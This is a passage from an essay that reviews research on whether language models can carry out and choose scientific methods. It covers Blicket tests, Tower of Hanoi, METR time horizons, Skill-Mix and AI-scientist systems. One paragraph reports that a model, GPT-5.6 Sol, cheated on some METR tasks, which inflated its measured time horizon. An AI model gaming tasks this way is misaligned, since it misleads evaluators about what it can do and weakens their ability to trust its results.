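For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55 per cent of questions with the smaller model and 30 per cent with the larger one. For the mathematical questions, this happened twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one, even though the sample contained answers to many of the arithmetic steps. The influential documents more often showed how to do the calculation. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 included documents that gave the method as a formula or as code. A document that helped with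 one slope question also tended to help with the others, as one would expect if the model had learned a procedure from it.

This is some of the most direct evidence for P3, because it links descriptions and demonstrations of a method in the training text to a model's use of that method on new numbers. But the methods were very simple, and Ruis and colleagues chose types of question that the models already got right at least 80 per cent of the time. They also examined only a small part of the training data, so they can't rule out that rarer documents containing the answers mattered more, though they think this is unlikely for sums as basic as (7 − 4) × 7.

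Scientific prose may not be the best material for learning to follow procedures. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trained models briefly on abstract data generated by simple algorithms before training them on ordinary language, code or mathematics, and this improved what the models learned later. A model could therefore develop part of its ability to follow steps from data with no scientific content, then learn the methods themselves from papers.

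Using a method unprompted may also require a model to combine facts from separate documents. One document might mention that a certain farm always lays out its trials in pairs, and another might explain that paired trials need a paired test. If a model chose this test for the farm's yields with neither document in its context, it would be doing out-of-context reasoning. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) cite studies by Berglund and colleagues and by Treutlein and colleagues in which language models inferred knowledge from scattered training information and applied it to later tasks. However, Vafa and colleagues question how robust such inferred knowledge is.

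### Nine objects and ten tests

In 2023 a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, tested whether GPT-4 could carry out a small investigation. They adapted a task from research on how children learn about causes. In the original task, a child plays with a machine that lights up and plays music when at least one of the objects on it is a "Blicket". The child then has to say which objects are Blickets.

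In the GPT-4 version, software described everything in words and replaced "Blicket" with an invented word, in case the model's training data included strategies for the original task. Each trial used nine objects that differed in colour, material and shape, and between three and eight of them were Blickets. In most set-ups, GPT-4 was first given four demonstrations, each with two to six random objects on the machine. In some, it could then choose up to ten sets of objects to test, stopping early if it was ready to answer. A trial counted as perfect only if GPT-4 classified all nine objects correctly.

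The team ran 25 trials of each of seven set-ups:

| What GPT-4 had to work with | Perfect trials |
|---|---|
| A description of the task only | 0% |
| Four demonstrations | 0% |
| Four demonstrations and an instruction to rely on them | 0% |
| Demonstrations and up to ten tests, in a running conversation | 0% |
| The same, plus informal notes that GPT-4 kept and updated | 4% |
| The same, with notes in a structured format that GPT-4 devised | 12% |
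| The same, with the best of those formats supplied from the start | 44% |

In the last three set-ups, the software included the current notes in each new prompt. The team concluded that keeping notes outside the network helped, and that more structured notes helped more.

The zeros in the first three rows are not surprising, because GPT-4 could not run any tests, and a demonstration in which the machine lights up only shows that at least one object in the group is a Blicket. The fourth row is more informative, because GPT-4 had ten tests and needed nine. It only had to put each object on the machine by itself and record whether the machine lit up.

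Scientific writing is full of advice to test one thing at a time. The same team found that GPT-4 could design reasonable experiments on paper. Its first designs for evaluating public campaigns about antibiotic resistance were very impractical. After the team prompted it to propose alternatives, criticise them and choose one, it produced designs in which they saw no clear remaining flaws. Although GPT-4 could write plausibly about experiments, it failed to complete one that needed nine steps.

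We can't tell from the success rates alone whether GPT-4 didn't think of testing the objects singly, or tested them sensibly and then lost track of the results. Better notes improved its performance, which suggests that keeping track was at least part of the problem. The team could have separated the two explanations by also testing GPT-4 with the one-sentence method in the prompt. If it had then succeeded, its difficulty would have been in using the method unprompted.

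The scoring may also exaggerate the differences. If GPT-4 classified each object independently with accuracy a, it would get all nine right with probability a⁹. Success rates of 4, 12 and 44 per cent would then correspond to accuracies of about 70, 79 and 91 per cent per object. With 25 trials per set-up, the differences among zero, one and three successes could easily be luck. The rise from three to eleven is harder to explain that way, but in the set-up with eleven successes, people had chosen the best format and supplied it. The team acknowledged that they had not tried enough tasks to draw broad conclusions.

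Much newer language models do far better at working out hidden rules, so GPT-4's failure in 2023 doesn't show a permanent limit. GPT-6 Astra, for example, got a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, although it learned from scored attempts as well as text. Its score also depended on a scaffold that preserved its reasoning, so a record of earlier work still seems to matter a great deal.

### When the algorithm is already in the prompt

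The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A short rule solves it for any number of disks. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest to its destination, and then moves the n − 1 disks on top of it. The player uses the same rule to move the n − 1 disks, and so on down to one. The solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

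*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested reasoning models on this puzzle and three others. Reasoning models are language models trained, largely through reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. They handled small towers well, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and then fell to nearly zero. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their length limit.

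Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to execute it. Performance did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same point. A critic suggested that the models had already memorised this famous algorithm and so gained nothing from seeing it again. Shojaee and colleagues therefore repeated the test with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle in which red and blue pieces have to change places, and again found no meaningful benefit. This is evidence against P3 in what should be an easy case, since the model had a complete description in context.

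Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the apparent failures of reasoning in the experiment were due to limits on output. Models sometimes stopped listing moves, and their output gave the length of the answer as the reason. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, their accuracy was very high, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Lawsen also pointed out that the models had received zero on some versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, that had no solution.

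The objection about River Crossing was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues later restricted that puzzle to smaller versions. The output limit is a weaker explanation for the failures on Tower of Hanoi. Lawsen estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens, so the 255 moves for eight disks need only about 2,550 of the 64,000 tokens the models could write. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models stop because they misjudge how much they can write. But Shojaee and colleagues found that the models usually made an illegal or wrong move long before the end of the solution, with the first mistake at around move 40 for eight disks.

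The programs still matter for P3. A model that writes a correct program has turned a description of a method into something that a scaffold with a code interpreter can run. Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools to study the model's own reasoning, which is a reasonable aim. But models may use tools in the argument about research, so the failure matters there mainly when a procedure can't be turned into a program. For example, a grower can leave the arithmetic of a t test to code, but a program of that sort can't read thirty papers and judge whether each one supports a claim.

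### Small errors over many steps

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single error ruins the result, its chance of completing t steps is pᵗ. At 99 per cent reliability per step, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Raising reliability to 99.9 per cent, an improvement that would barely show on a test of single steps, increases that chance to about 90 per cent.

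This arithmetic can produce something like the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi even if the error rate never changes:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no error at 99% per move | Chance of no error at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A constant error rate can't be the whole explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. It also solved five-disk towers, which need 31 moves, with almost perfect accuracy, but could not solve a River Crossing puzzle that needed 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. If so, the model's reliability depended on how often examples of the procedure appeared in its training text.

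In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured execution separately from planning and knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. If "table" stood for 40 and "river" for −15, the total after these two words would be 25. The model didn't have to work out what to do or remember anything from training.

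Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first step. But when they had to answer without writing out any working, even the best model in the first experiment, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models went more turns without a mistake than smaller ones, although the task needed no extra knowledge.

The models also became less accurate as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues altered the record of each model's earlier answers so that a chosen proportion of the totals were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the more errors the model made at turn 100. They call this self-conditioning. A plausible reason is that a network trained to continue text will continue a record full of mistakes with another mistake. Very large models did well with a long record if it was correct, but still did worse when it contained errors.

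Reasoning models did not show this effect. Qwen3 models that were set to think before answering had the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to aim for success and not just a likely continuation, or that the models may have ignored their old answers because they worked out each turn afresh.

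In a final test, Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models managed no more than six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its result would imply about one error in 10,000 additions. This estimate is rough because a model can add the numbers in groups and may correct its own mistakes.

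These results make it hard to argue that language models are inherently unable to follow long procedures. They are less clear evidence that models learn this ability from text, since reinforcement learning helped produce the most reliable models. The task was also much simpler than research, where the right next step often depends on the result of the last one.

Checking changes the arithmetic, because an error no longer has to ruin the result. Suppose a model is wrong on 1 per cent of steps, a check catches nine errors in ten without rejecting correct work, and the model repeats a rejected step until it passes. With e for the error rate and c for the share of errors caught, the chance that a step ends in an undetected error is

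e(1 − c) / (1 − ec)

which is about 0.1 per cent here. The check has raised the reliability of each step from 99 to 99.9 per cent, and the chance of completing 100 steps from 37 to 90 per cent. Where it is possible to check only the final result, repeating the whole procedure also works. Five independent attempts, each with a 37 per cent chance, give about a 90 per cent chance that at least one is right.

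Some methods have built-in checks. In Baldwin's t test, the six deviations from the average difference must add up to zero, so any other total means the model has made an error. But a check helps less if it tends to miss the kinds of errors the model makes. Sinha and colleagues found that prompting models to verify their own answers did not fully eliminate self-conditioning, in which earlier mistakes in the context make later ones more likely. Removing the earlier answers from the context did reduce it. A code interpreter is a better check on arithmetic because the model's earlier mistakes don't make it more likely to calculate incorrectly.

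### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

A model can be reliable on familiar cases and still have learned the wrong thing. For example, it might learn which conclusions usually follow certain kinds of yield table without learning to calculate the threshold. Vafa and colleagues studied this possibility with planets, where the right rule is well known. Kepler's laws describe the shape and timing of orbits. Newton's laws explain them by a force, which also applies to problems that have nothing to do with orbits:

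F = Gm₁m₂/r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

Vafa and colleagues simulated planets orbiting their suns and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict a planet's next position. The training data contained 10 million sequences, or 20 billion tokens. The model's predictions became extremely accurate, even for solar systems it had not been trained on. They then trained it further on a few examples to predict the force on a planet. If the model had learned Newton's mechanics to predict the orbits, those examples should have been enough for it to predict the force.

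The predicted forces were poor. When Vafa and colleagues used a program to find the formula that best matched them, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, including

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

which doesn't even contain the distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law when it started from a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, so the task was possible. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the transformer had learned a collection of rules of thumb that worked for predicting positions.

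Something similar happened with the board game Othello. Models that nearly always chose legal moves often failed to reconstruct the board correctly, but the boards they produced frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The models had learned as much about the board as they needed for the prediction task.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the orbit model represented space. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token. The network started training with no information that bin 3,500 was next to bin 3,501, and it never fully learned the layout. A network has to work out distances accurately to calculate a force that depends on them.

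Liu and colleagues instead gave their transformers ordinary continuous coordinates and added small random errors to the positions during training, so that the models learned to recover from their own inaccuracies. A model given the previous 100 positions encoded the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly in its internal activity, which is something like Kepler's description. With only the last two positions, the model encoded the force almost perfectly, as Newton's account requires. Two positions are enough in Newton's mechanics because they fix both where the planet is and how fast it is moving.

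The transformer can therefore learn the underlying rule, but it can also predict accurately without learning it. The model with the longer context made better predictions, so training for accuracy alone would have favoured the ellipse over the force. Liu and colleagues also knew which law they wanted when they shortened the model's context and searched its activity for forces. A scientist studying an unknown phenomenon would not know which law to look for.

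Neither orbit model was trained on physics text. A GPT-4-style model has seen Newton's law many times in training, so it has to recognise when to use the law rather than discover it from positions. Vafa and colleagues ran a small test of this recognition with three reasoning models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). In each prompt, they gave 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun at the origin, with an unexplained "outcome" for 10 of them, and asked for the remaining outcomes. The outcomes were the strength of the gravitational force, which they did not mention in the prompt.

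Anyone who guesses that the outcome follows the inverse-square law can solve the problem with one known value. In the example that Vafa and colleagues print, a planet at (−26.06, −7.01) has an outcome of 0.0000291. Its squared distance from the sun is 26.06² + 7.01², or about 728.3, and multiplying that by the outcome gives 0.0212. Because the masses don't change, this product should be the same at every position, and it is also 0.0212 at another known point. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is about 656.5, so the outcome should be 0.0212 divided by 656.5, or about 0.0000323.

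Most of the models' predictions were poor. All three models could almost certainly have stated Newton's law and applied it to a textbook question, so this looks like a failure to use a known method unprompted. However, the test covered only five solar systems, and even a model that recognised the law would have had to produce hundreds of values accurately. Naming the law in the prompt would show how much of the difficulty came from recognising it and how much from calculating the values.

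### How long a task models could complete in 2026

METR measures execution on more realistic work, mostly in software, using time horizons. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the 50 per cent horizon rose from 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, to 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. Lee gives 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Epoch AI's figure for the same model is somewhat higher.

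The interval is so wide because METR had too few hard tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the original tasks took human contractors eight hours or less. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* counts 228 tasks, of which only 5 take people 16 hours or longer. By May 2026 the estimate for the best model had reached about 16 hours, which METR described as the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks.

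In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that success half the time is a low standard for work that has to be reliable. He also attributes much of the recent progress to code interpreters, verification and other software around the models. The second point would be a problem for a claim about networks alone, but not for an argument that already includes tools.

Even a model with a long time horizon on these tasks may not do as well at ordinary work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its human times are probably too long, because the people it timed knew less about the task's background than professionals would in their own jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* adds that a computer can score every task and that few tasks heavily penalize mistakes. Mistakes in research can be much more serious. For example, a grower who spreads nitrogen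 on the wrong strips can't undo it that season.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that time horizons on real work are far shorter than the charts suggest. OpenAI's internal time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's results predicted.

Execution became even harder to measure when a model could pass a task without doing it. Metavert describes METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. Its time horizon was about 11.3 hours with the cheating runs counted as failures, 71 hours with them excluded, and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. A model that cheats has not carried out the procedure, so 11.3 hours is the safest of the three figures as evidence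 for P3, although the model might have completed some of those tasks if it had not cheated.

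## Choosing and combining methods

A model that could carry out every method in a soybean trial would still need someone to plan the trial. That person has to decide that nitrogen is worth testing, choose paired strips over treating half the field, and randomise the strips before spreading any nitrogen. They also have to notice if a flooded corner spoils two strips, and decide after the harvest whether to stop or study the question for another season. According to P4, a language model can make such choices for a problem that is new to it.

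Trying every option would take too long. Suppose a field of science has 100 methods and a project uses five different ones in a particular order. The number of possible sequences is

100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96 = 9,034,502,400

A computer that tested one sequence a minute would need about 17,000 years to test them all, and the grower can test only one a year. Many sequences are absurd, such as those that run a t test before the harvest, and anyone can rule them out, but a great many sensible ones remain. Most methods also have settings to choose, such as the number of strips.

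A researcher with the judgement to narrow each of the five choices to three methods would have only 3⁵, or 243, sequences to consider. But if each shortlist has an independent 90 per cent chance of including the right method, the chance that all five do is only 59 per cent (0.9⁵). These shortlists are heuristics in Simon's sense, and P4 depends on how good a model's heuristics are.

### Combinations missing from the training text

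One worry about P4 is that a model might only repeat combinations of methods that it has read about. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, give a reason to expect more than repetition. They suppose that an unknown process picks several basic skills at random and produces a passage that readers can understand only by using all of them. They define a model's competence at a skill as the share of multiple-choice questions it answers correctly about passages that need that skill, and its competence at a combination as the same share for passages that need every skill in it.

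Arora and Goyal then use a scaling law, an experimental finding about how a model's prediction error falls as the model and its training data grow. Some of the error is unavoidable, because a human writer could continue most passages in several ways. The avoidable part falls by about half when the number of parameters and the amount of data both increase tenfold. Arora and Goyal assume that this part closely tracks the model's wrong answers to the questions. Since passages mix skills at random, a small number of wrong answers can't lower competence much on a large share of the skills, or of their combinations. They prove that competence at combinations improves almost as fast as competence at single skills.

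Most of those combinations can't have been in the training text. With 10,000 basic skills, there are about 400 trillion sets of four. RedPajama, a large public training dataset, has at most about 50 billion sentences. Even a tenth of the sets would outnumber those sentences by about 800 to one, so a model that is competent at a tenth of the sets must be able to handle combinations it has never read.

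*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) points out that the theory doesn't specify what the basic skills are or how they combine in practice. The theory also concerns existing passages, so the model only has to understand a combination of skills that someone else chose.

In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) tested whether models could combine skills in new ways. They listed 101 language skills, such as metaphor and simple logical deduction, and 100 uncommon topics, such as sewing and duelling. For each question, they drew k skills and one topic at random and asked for a short text on the topic that used all k skills in at most k − 1 sentences. GPT-4 graded the answers, and the best of each model's three attempts counted. In a harder version, Yu and colleagues left out the 17 most common skills and gave no credit for a skill that the answer mentioned by name.

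| Skills to combine (k) | GPT-3.5, full marks | GPT-4, full marks | GPT-4, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 94% | 95% |
| 3 | 20% | 68% | 66% |
| 4 | 8% | 52% | 48% |
| 5 | 4% | 36% | 12% |
| 6 | not tested | 29% | 8% |

To estimate how many of these combinations GPT-4 could have read, let p be the average share of training sentences that show a given skill, q the share that are about a given topic, and L the number of sentences. If skills occur independently, the expected number of sentences with a particular combination is

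pᵏ × q × L

Yu and colleagues estimate that p is at most 0.0144, q at most 0.0022 and L at most 50 billion. With these values, the training text contains at most about one in a thousand combinations of six skills. GPT-4 got full marks on 8 per cent of the six-skill combinations it was given, so nearly all its successes were new combinations. By the same reasoning, at least two fifths of its successes with five skills were new. Yu and colleagues checked the assumption of independence only for pairs of skills, but it would have to be badly wrong to change the result for six.

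This is good evidence that a GPT-4-style model can combine skills in ways it has not read. However, the prompt named and defined the skills and gave an example of each, which is help that a researcher with a new problem does not get. An experiment also has to work, while the text in Skill-Mix only had to make sense.

### From a problem to a proposal

GPT-4 was fairly good at recognising a bad choice of method. Lehr, Caliskan and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT as Research Scientist*, gave it fictional plans for psychology studies with flaws such as stopping data collection as soon as the result became significant. On a ten-point scale for noticing and correcting the flaws, GPT-4 averaged 8.9 when they were blatant and 7.3 when they were only implied. GPT-3.5 averaged 5.4 and 4.1. However, psychologists have written a great deal about these particular mistakes.

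Proposing a method is harder than criticising one. In *FrontierScience Bench*, Li, Torres-Garcia and colleagues (2025) took 88 AI papers published in 2024 and removed the methods, the results and any hints about the methods elsewhere in the text. They asked GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to write the missing methods. A panel of models then scored each proposal from 1 to 10 for how closely it matched the original. All four models averaged between 3 and 3.5. Their proposals had some of the basic steps but lacked the details the field would expect.

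These scores are hard to interpret because they measure resemblance, so a model that proposed a different method would score badly even if its method worked better. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also acknowledge that they did not run any of the proposed methods.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had researchers carry out ideas proposed by people and by a language model. In an earlier study, expert reviewers had rated research ideas about language processing without knowing who wrote them. They judged ideas from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet more novel than ideas from human experts. For the follow-up, 43 researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea, 19 from people and 24 from the model. They spent an average of 103 hours each and could change details such as the dataset, but not the core method. Another group of 58 experts reviewed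 the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The model's ideas fell significantly more in score than the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas ended up ahead on every measure, but with only 43 projects these final differences were not statistically significant. We can therefore conclude that the model's ideas were initially overrated, but not that they were worse than the human ideas.

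The experts' scores for the proposals were mostly weak predictors of the scores after execution, which suggests that human researchers can't judge an idea very well by reading it either. P4 should therefore not require foresight that people lack. But researchers usually discover that an idea is bad by starting to work on it, and a model that chooses methods needs some way to find this out too.

TF-Bench, which Yu and Qiu (2026) describe in *More Than Can Be Said*, concerns an even earlier stage, when a researcher vaguely senses that something is wrong but has not yet formed a question. It contains 52 short prompts in four fields. One prompt for climate research consists only of a remark that some luggage would not fit until somebody rearranged it, and a question about whether the arrangement was the problem all along. Yu and Qiu's system, InciteResearch, asks questions to draw out the hunch,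 then looks for a hidden assumption that researchers could feasibly drop but nobody has. It then turns the result into a proposal and checks whether a simpler method would do.

On a five-point scale, InciteResearch averaged 4.25 for novelty and 4.40 for impact, compared with 3.67 and 3.81 for a model with an ordinary prompt. It scored lower on feasibility, at 3.09 against 3.44. Without the step of looking for an assumption to drop, its novelty score fell to 3.50. Two other models gave these scores, and their ratings agreed moderately well with those of two professors who rated a sample.

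Nobody carried out these proposals, and Si and colleagues' results give some reason to distrust high novelty scores for untested ideas. The hunches were also partly artificial, because Yu and Qiu had the model Grok 4.3 draft them before people refined them. Still, TF-Bench suggests that a fixed procedure can help turn a vague complaint into a question, though the system still starts from somebody's complaint.

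### Projects from idea to finished paper

Some systems run a whole computational project. The best known, The AI Scientist, proposes ideas, searches the literature, writes and runs code, and writes up the results. Its first version started from human-written code templates, and its experiments were often short-sighted, according to *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025). The second version writes its own starting code and searches a tree of experiments. It tries several variants, keeps the best-performing code, and branches again from there.

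In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) submitted three papers generated by an AI system to a conference workshop on the limitations of deep learning. They gave the system the workshop's theme and selected its most promising outputs at each stage, but did not edit them. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review were AI-generated, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance, and the other two scored below it. The workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions. Yamada and colleagues judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32 per cent.

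One success in three overstates what the system could do alone, because Yamada and colleagues filtered its outputs. They argue that the filtering only saved money, since the system would have produced the same three papers anyway, along with others. That is true, but the system would not have picked out those three to submit, and picking the promising outputs is part of the judgement that P4 attributes to the model.

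*CodeScientist* (Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account of what people contributed and how much survived checking. The system it describes runs experiments on AI agents in simulated environments. People gave the system 57 papers to draw ideas from and ten samples of working code. An expert chose which ideas to pursue and commented briefly on each, and people checked the results. The system made five attempts at each chosen idea, and 41 per cent of the attempts ran to completion. On average, an attempt took about two hours and cost about four dollars.

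| Stage | Ideas remaining |
|---|---|
| The system generated ideas | about 2,000 |
| An expert chose some from a sample of these | 50 |
| The system flagged an interesting result | 19 |
| Most of three outside reviewers accepted the paper as sound and new | 13 |
| The result survived a check of the code and a larger rerun | 6 |

In a pilot with no human input, only 2 of 100 ideas led to a result that passed an internal review. When Jansen and colleagues reran the 50 chosen ideas without the expert's comments, they again got four of the six discoveries. This suggests that choosing the ideas mattered more than commenting on them, though the numbers are too small to be sure.

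Most of the failures came from poor judgement about methods. Three effects disappeared when the internal reviewer reran the experiment with more samples. Several experiments compared a new agent with one that acted at random, which almost any agent can beat, when they should have used a standard agent. One paper reported that an agent did better because it built and verified a map of the relations between things around it, but in the code the agent never used the map and picked its actions at random. Two of the three outside reviewers had accepted this paper as sound because they saw only the write-up.

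Jansen and colleagues note that many of the system's experiments didn't follow good research practice, even when the prompt included instructions to do so. The model had the relevant rules in its context and could presumably have explained them, but it didn't apply them, so a fuller description would not have fixed the problem.

Other systems made similar mistakes. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) lists six mistakes that Trehan and colleagues found in four attempts to produce machine learning papers autonomously. The systems fell back on habits from training, drifted from the plan when the code became difficult, lost track during long projects and declared success too early. They also had too little knowledge of the field and chose weak experiments.

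Most of these results come from models that have since been replaced by much stronger ones. When Yamada and colleagues ran The AI Scientist with newer models, an automated reviewer rated its papers higher. That reviewer agrees with human decisions about as well as human reviewers agree with one another. But people still make many of the larger choices. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a system that worked on computational physics for six days, from the literature search to the manuscript. People chose the field, supplied selected background knowledge and decided when the work would be reviewed.

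### Whether a model can learn taste

Researchers often call this kind of judgement "taste", and they disagree about whether a machine can learn it. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) argues that a system can't work out from the score it is trying to raise which directions to abandon or which results deserve a closer look. Without guidance from elsewhere, such a system tends to keep making small refinements to its best result so far. The project's remedy was a program that holds one researcher's taste. The system consults this program whenever it has to choose a direction. This supports the view that direction has to come from outside the score, but it weakens the view that taste can't be written down, since the program must hold at least some of it in a form software can look up.

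Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, tried to teach models taste through examples. They used reinforcement learning to train models on 720,341 pairs of papers, each pair from the same field and period, to predict from the titles and abstracts which paper had more citations. A 30-billion-parameter model improved from 69.7 to 82.7 per cent accuracy. On papers from 2025, after the training period, it improved from 71.7 to 83.1 per cent. A version trained only on computer science also improved at judging physics papers, from 64.4 to 70.9 per cent, so some of what it learned carries over between fields.

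GPT-5.4 scored 81.6 per cent on the main test without this special training. Its general training may have given it similar taste, which would support P4. Its training data may also have included information about how these papers were received, since they all appeared before 2025.

Tong and colleagues then trained another model to propose ideas, using a trained judge model to supply the reward. Three leading models rated its ideas better than those it produced without this training about four times in five. As with TF-Bench, nobody tested the ideas.

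The main difficulty is that citations reflect what a field values. Learning this is reasonable for ordinary research, because useful work tends to attract citations. But a judge trained on citations in the 1770s might well have rated Lavoisier's work poorly. Tong and colleagues accept that some important papers get few citations at first. Their pairs also leave out abandoned projects, which are mostly missing from the published record.

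Predicting whether an idea will work is a stricter test, because the prediction can be checked against experimental results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), models such as o3 did no better than chance at picking which of two AI research ideas would perform better. A system trained for the task was right 63.6 per cent of the time. That would help someone decide what to try first, but more than a third of the system's picks would still be wrong.

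Newer models have done better than chance. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) had five of them predict how much each idea would change a score on small machine learning problems. Their predictions were good enough to help decide which ideas to run, but not to replace running them. All five underestimated the size of large changes. Such a model would be a sensible guide to routine improvements but could easily miss the rare idea that changes a score a great deal.

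### Set problems and open ones

If someone else supplies the problem and a way to score the answer, the best models of late 2026 choose experiments at least as well as experts do. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) set eight new problems in AI research, such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested only described experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. The 24 human experts also used this second model, so differences in programming skill could not affect the comparison.

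Jaffe and Sherburn measured taste by how much computing time a researcher's experiments needed to reach a given score:

compute multiplier = expert's hours / model's hours

If the expert needed 40 hours on a processor to reach a score and a model needed 20, the multiplier is 2. At least two experts attempted each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the better result. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. The next model Jaffe and Sherburn report, Claude Fable 5.1, averaged 1.7, but its interval includes 1, so it may have been no better than the experts.

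To do well at this, a model has to select methods, put them in order, notice when an experiment is failing and decide when to stop. These are most of the choices in P4, and TasteVal is the strongest evidence that models can make them on problems that are not in their training text. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems for their quick feedback and easily checked results. A model that can run dozens of experiments in 40 hours has time to correct a poor early choice, whereas the soybean grower would not discover one until harvest.

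In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models had to find their own questions. Kanke gave them seven papers on language processing, all published in the previous few months. Each model proposed small experiments inspired by each paper, predicted the results and ranked its proposals. Other AI agents then carried out nearly all 415 proposals, including those ranked last, and three models judged the results.

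They judged 194 of the experiments, a little under half, to be sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. Models that had read only the paper listed obvious next steps, and about 44 per cent of all the proposals matched one of them. About 5 per cent opened a new direction. For one paper, the four larger models all proposed the same experiment first, whether they worked alone or as a team.

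The models proposed worthwhile experiments but were less good at ranking them. A model's top-ranked experiment was the judges' favourite more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke found no evidence that it was a better choice than the experiment the model had written down first.

We shouldn't read too much into the small share of unusual ideas. Kanke did not give the same papers to human researchers, who might also have proposed mostly obvious experiments, since most science is normal science in Kuhn's sense. Two models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, produced two thirds of the proposals that went beyond the paper in an unobvious way, so the ability varies a lot between models and may improve quickly. The judges were also models, including two of the six that Kanke tested.

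P4 therefore looks true for routine problems, where the goal is clear and a wrong choice soon shows up in the results. For unusual problems, where someone has to decide what to measure or which accepted idea to question, the evidence is thinner. It comes mostly from judgements of proposals, and Si and colleagues found such judgements unreliable. This evidence does not show that models can't make these choices, but AI developers do not seem to rely on models for them yet. Kanke cites a METR assessment of agents inside four leading AI developers, which found no evidence that any of these companies let agents set research agendas or make budget decisions. The companies may doubt the agents' taste, or they may want to keep people responsible for those decisions.

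## Observation and work in the laboratory

Someone has to spread the nitrogen on a soybean field, drive the harvester and weigh the crop. A language model can only take in and produce data such as text and images, so P5 assumes that tools can do the physical work and report the results. Systems such as The AI Scientist avoid this problem because their experiments are all code. In a laboratory, tools have to turn the model's text into movements of liquids and samples, then record what happens as text or images that the model can use.

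### From a protocol to a reading

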